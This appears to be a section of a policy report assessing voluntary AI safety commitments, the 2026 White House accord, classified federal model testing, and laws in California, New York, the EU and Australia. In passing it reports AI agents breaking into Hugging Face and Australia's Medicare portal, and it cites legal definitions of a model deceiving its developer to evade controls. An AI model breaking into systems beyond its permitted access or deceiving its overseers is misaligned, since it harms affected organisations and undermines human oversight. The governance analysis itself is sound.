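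| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests or audits | What joining brings | What failing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Competing private certifiers | The same certifiers | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Loss of that protection |
| California's SB 813 | Existing standards bodies and IVOs, under state criteria | IVOs | An audit that counts as evidence in court | No penalty under the law |
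| Google's FARO | Each company at first, then the FARO | Independent auditors | Easier sales abroad, if other governments agree | Unclear at first, possibly exclusion from the US market later |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies | The body, national laboratories and outside auditors | Prestige and early practice with the tests | Nothing formal at first, then exclusion from the US market |
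| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The authority | Outside testers, and perhaps the authority | Influence over standards, and perhaps less pressure for laws | Undecided |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC and the auditors it accredits | Reassurance for customers and insurers | Loss of the certificate |
| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation | The organisation audits states, which regulate developers | Trade with certified states | Loss of trade for the whole country |
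| Certification of AGI (expert report to the Council of Presidents) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei, June 2026 (mandatory) | Federal law and an agency | Qualified third parties | Permission to release a model | A blocked or reversed release |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers jointly | Evaluators with permanent access | Public trust, and an antitrust waiver if government agrees | No stated penalty |

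## What have voluntary arrangements for AI achieved, and have they led to law?

Most certification schemes designed for frontier AI have not been put into practice, but AI companies have been making voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023. These promises can be judged by how many leading developers made them, whether the developers kept them, whether they behaved differently as a result, and whether any of the promises became law. Changed behaviour is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without a promise.

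### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July these four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments, including to test models before release, share information about dangers, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

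Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. They scored the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

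The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Weak security would be serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

However, the low score of 17% measures what outsiders could confirm, so it doesn't prove that security was weak. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. Wang and colleagues' main complaint is that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell whether a company that disclosed little was being careless or discreet.

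Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports are also useful advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so they could measure compliance but not whether signing had changed it. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's practices. If so, the better performers joined first, the opposite of what Edelman found with privacy seals, and their scores are little evidence of what signing achieved.

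Part of the scheme became binding in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments continued.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own rules

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

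Wildeford's newsletter essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. METR's review later in 2025 covered 12 companies with such policies, all among the 20 Seoul signatories.

The rush of documents just before the deadline is some of the best evidence that a voluntary scheme changed what companies did, because customers had not begun asking for safety frameworks that month. But the rush shows only that companies published frameworks, and those frameworks could have undemanding thresholds.

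At least one framework has also affected a product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had written down the threshold and the response beforehand. It had also designed the tests and judged the results itself, and it could rewrite the policy, which it did that same month in ways that outside observers thought weakened several commitments. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no outside body could object to the revision or demand a justification.

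Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

One reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer. But this is also a good argument for a binding rule, which would stop all of them at once. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for companies without a lead, and nobody had the job of ruling on whether the promise had been broken. Wildeford recalls an earlier case, in which Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise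 in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Companies are most likely to drop a voluntary promise when keeping it starts to hurt their business, which is also when the public most needs them to keep it.

### Federal testing behind closed doors

The US government tests some models before their release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute, part of the standards agency NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include all frontier companies. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI were also testing models with CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Participation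 has grown from two companies to at least five, but outsiders can't tell how often CAISI's findings have changed a model.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how it works:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develops a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skills.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are skilled enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
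3. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model whose main danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

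The agencies had until 1 August to finish. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could use new models at home and abroad. In August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

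Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train for it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this but distinguishes the test from the threshold. Export rules for encryption have long stated publicly the key length at which they apply, while the government kept its assessment methods classified, so a company could at least work out whether it was covered.

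The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

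The review process may have another gap. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a partisan account of an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says the process exempts open-source models. If that is correct, and open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, the review could delay the spread of a dangerous capability only briefly.

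It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. De Mooy writes that in the weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Any company thinking of refusing a review must know that the government can stop its product in other ways. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. High participation would therefore not show that companies cooperate without pressure.

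### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, amid growing public concern about that summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page document as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring its models and keeping them from breaking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

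The accord's promise of an outside auditor goes further than the 2023 commitments, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, adds that it doesn't say who is qualified to audit or what independence means, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter qualifications, but she is probably right, given how badly auditors in Gujarat performed when factories chose and paid them.

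The first news of results came on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they agreed:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for monitoring models and their access to other systems | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
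| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The dates are an improvement on the accord, which had none. But a developer could hire an auditor on the last day of December and hold its board review a month later. Even a basic audit takes weeks, so the first reviews will probably rely mostly on what developers say about themselves.

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their leaders had opposed a federal watchdog for AI. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). All six companies probably signed partly because the accord required so little of them. A scheme with real penalties might have achieved more, even with fewer members.

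### A certificate and a code

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, has good participation, with several leading developers certified. It has entered law less directly. The European standards bodies wrote a separate quality-management standard to support the AI Act. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as first passed, gave companies a legal defence if they found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework or an equivalent. That law covered decisions such as hiring and lending, not the development of frontier models.

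The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works differently because the law came first. The AI Act's duties for developers of these models were due to take effect in August 2025, before formal standards were ready, so independent experts drafted the code, which was published that July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act until formal standards replace it.

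OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. The Commission's power to fine these developers, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to build a record of compliance. Unlike the American schemes, the code is backed by a law that imposes the same duties on developers that don't sign.

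### Do voluntary schemes prepare the law?

If voluntary arrangements lead to law, we should expect the laws to borrow from them and companies to accept those laws more easily. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, fits this pattern best. Most of its duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework much like those promised at Seoul. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

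The law deliberately borrowed from developers' voluntary frameworks. According to its opening findings, major developers had already adopted such frameworks, but their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

SB 53 made voluntary promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it let companies decide what to promise. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, California law could therefore require the company to explain the change but not to keep the pledge. Nobody could have required even an explanation a year earlier.

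New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. However, the act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

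Voluntary frameworks may have made these laws easier to pass while limiting what they required. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, neither of which SB 53 requires. Its author introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so some legislators were ready to act without waiting for the companies' promises. The voluntary schemes may have influenced the form of the law more than the decision to legislate.

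A law that copies existing practice can also copy its gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Legislators wrote the definition before the incidents of 2026, and it now looks too narrow.

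### Do they displace it?

In 1985 American regulators chose not to write a rule that Congress had asked for, partly because the nuclear industry had its own training programme. Evidence of the same effect in AI would be officials citing a voluntary scheme as their reason for dropping or blocking a law.

The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge them, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law. That law is one of the few in America to give a voluntary AI standard legal weight. Pillsbury adds that a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state laws.

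The campaign against state laws began six months before the June order and nine months before the accord, so neither could have caused it. The administration opposes state laws mainly because it fears that many different rules would slow American companies down. It would probably oppose them even if no company had ever signed a voluntary commitment.

The combination could still displace law in practice. If Congress overrode state laws and put nothing binding in their place, the classified testing and the accord would be most of what was left. But a federal law could override state laws and still leave developers with stricter duties than they have now. De Mooy describes another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

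The June order is a weaker example than it first appears of companies replacing a binding rule with a voluntary one. Trump refused to sign a draft on 21 May because he thought it could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reports that the draft contained a mandatory 90-day review and that objections from Silicon Valley were decisive. But BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, finds only two notable differences. The final order shortened the period of access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and it required officials to consult the commerce secretary. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

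BGR doesn't describe the draft's review as mandatory, and its account is probably more reliable on this point because BGR compared the documents clause by clause. If BGR is right, the industry shortened a scheme that was voluntary all along. That shows how much influence companies have over the terms, but not that a voluntary scheme replaced a law.

The accord is more likely to have displaced binding law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that calls for regulation were growing when the White House chose what the president called "self-policing". Officials can now point to the accord when asked what they are doing about AI. But the accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops, and there is no sign that the president would have supported a binding law without it. A White House task force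 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027. If it recommends against legislation because the companies already have auditors, that would be much stronger evidence that the accord displaced law.

A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory without any legislature voting on it. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers take part in the NSA's process, those that refuse may face informal pressure, and participation could become part of what counts as reasonable care. Developers would then have an obligation with no published criteria and no right of appeal. This could be worse for them than a statute, and it is not obviously better for the public, because outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good.

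### Australia after the Medicare breach

In September 2024, the Australian government introduced a voluntary AI safety standard and proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI. Its national AI plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. OpenAI's agent then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. On 10 November 2026, less than seven weeks after the public learned of the breach, the government announced that it would legislate.

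Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties for frontier developers: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt when the standards change. On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations from its review of the breach and accepted them all. They include considering compulsory deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by AI systems and criminal penalties for serious misconduct.

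The incident explains the timing far better than the voluntary standard does. More than two years of voluntary guidance had not produced a law, but one breach that did comparatively little damage led to a commitment to pass one. Earlier promises and laws help explain the content. Companies had already promised published frameworks and independent evaluation at Seoul and in the White House accord, and California and the EU had partly written these into law. Legislators in a hurry tend to use what already exists, so voluntary schemes may matter most just after an accident, when somebody needs a list of workable duties within weeks.

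Australia has not changed its law yet. The government hasn't said which companies a new law would cover, what would count as an incident or how large the fines would be. It also has to decide how far it may use a company's own report against that company. A parliamentary committee favours more protection for companies that report their own incidents, which should bring in more reports but could let a negligent developer escape punishment.

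### What else could explain the record?

| Arrangement | Participation | Compliance | Changed conduct | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | 53% on average, judged from public evidence | Unclear, because there are no earlier scores | Partly, until January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | 12 had a framework in 2025 | Yes for publication, occasionally for safeguards | Yes, in California and New York |
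| CAISI agreements | At least five companies | Not public | Not public | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Not public | Unclear | No, and it excludes licensing |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | First deadlines on 31 December | Too early to tell | No, though it mentions the possibility |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Several leading developers | Certifiers check it | Little evidence for frontier safety | A legal defence in Colorado's 2024 act |
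| EU code, 2025 | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Little record yet | Unclear | Helps to apply an existing law |

The column on changed conduct is the weakest, partly because so much is secret and partly because companies have commercial reasons to do many of these things. They protect model weights because the weights are their most valuable property, and they seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because large customers ask for them. Public pressure also came at the same time as most of the promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tightened their controls on agents after the summer's incidents, two months or less before the accord included a similar request to developers, so nobody can separate the accord's effect from that of the earlier embarrassment.

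Future studies could improve by recording what companies do before they sign and comparing signers with similar companies that don't sign. That comparison is hard when nearly every leading developer signs. The dates in the accord could help a little. If all six companies had no auditor before and hire one in the last two weeks of December, the deadline was probably part of the reason.

### What critics and defenders conclude

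Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a step towards regulation. Companies can find out which practices work before legislators make them compulsory, and courts can use common practice to judge whether a developer was negligent. He also argues that companies keep their promises partly because they fear what a government might do if they don't. They probably fear California, the European Union and now Australia more than the US federal government, as the president has said he will not hold the industry back.

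Wildeford thinks stronger measures will soon be necessary, because competition rewards companies that cut corners and AI may develop too fast for customs to become law in the usual way. He has reason to worry about speed. California's law took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, and over roughly that period, the time horizon METR measured for leading models grew about 90-fold.

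Rost judges voluntary commitments more harshly. He rated six ways of governing AI against six requirements from political theory, and voluntary commitments by developers did worst, failing four. The companies write the rules, judge their own compliance and can change the terms on their own, and people affected by their decisions have no way to contest them. Rost made all the ratings himself, using a test he designed, and another analyst might be more generous. He acknowledges that developers have built more safety measures than any law required. He also says he can't tell whether the commitments fail because they are voluntary or because the models are so capable.

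Wang and colleagues want governments to write better voluntary commitments that the public can check, that fit each company's role, and that specify exactly what evidence would show a company had complied. The 2026 accord does poorly on all three. It sends auditors' reports to each company's own directors without requiring anyone to publish them, places the same requirements on Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as on OpenAI, and doesn't define an adequate audit.
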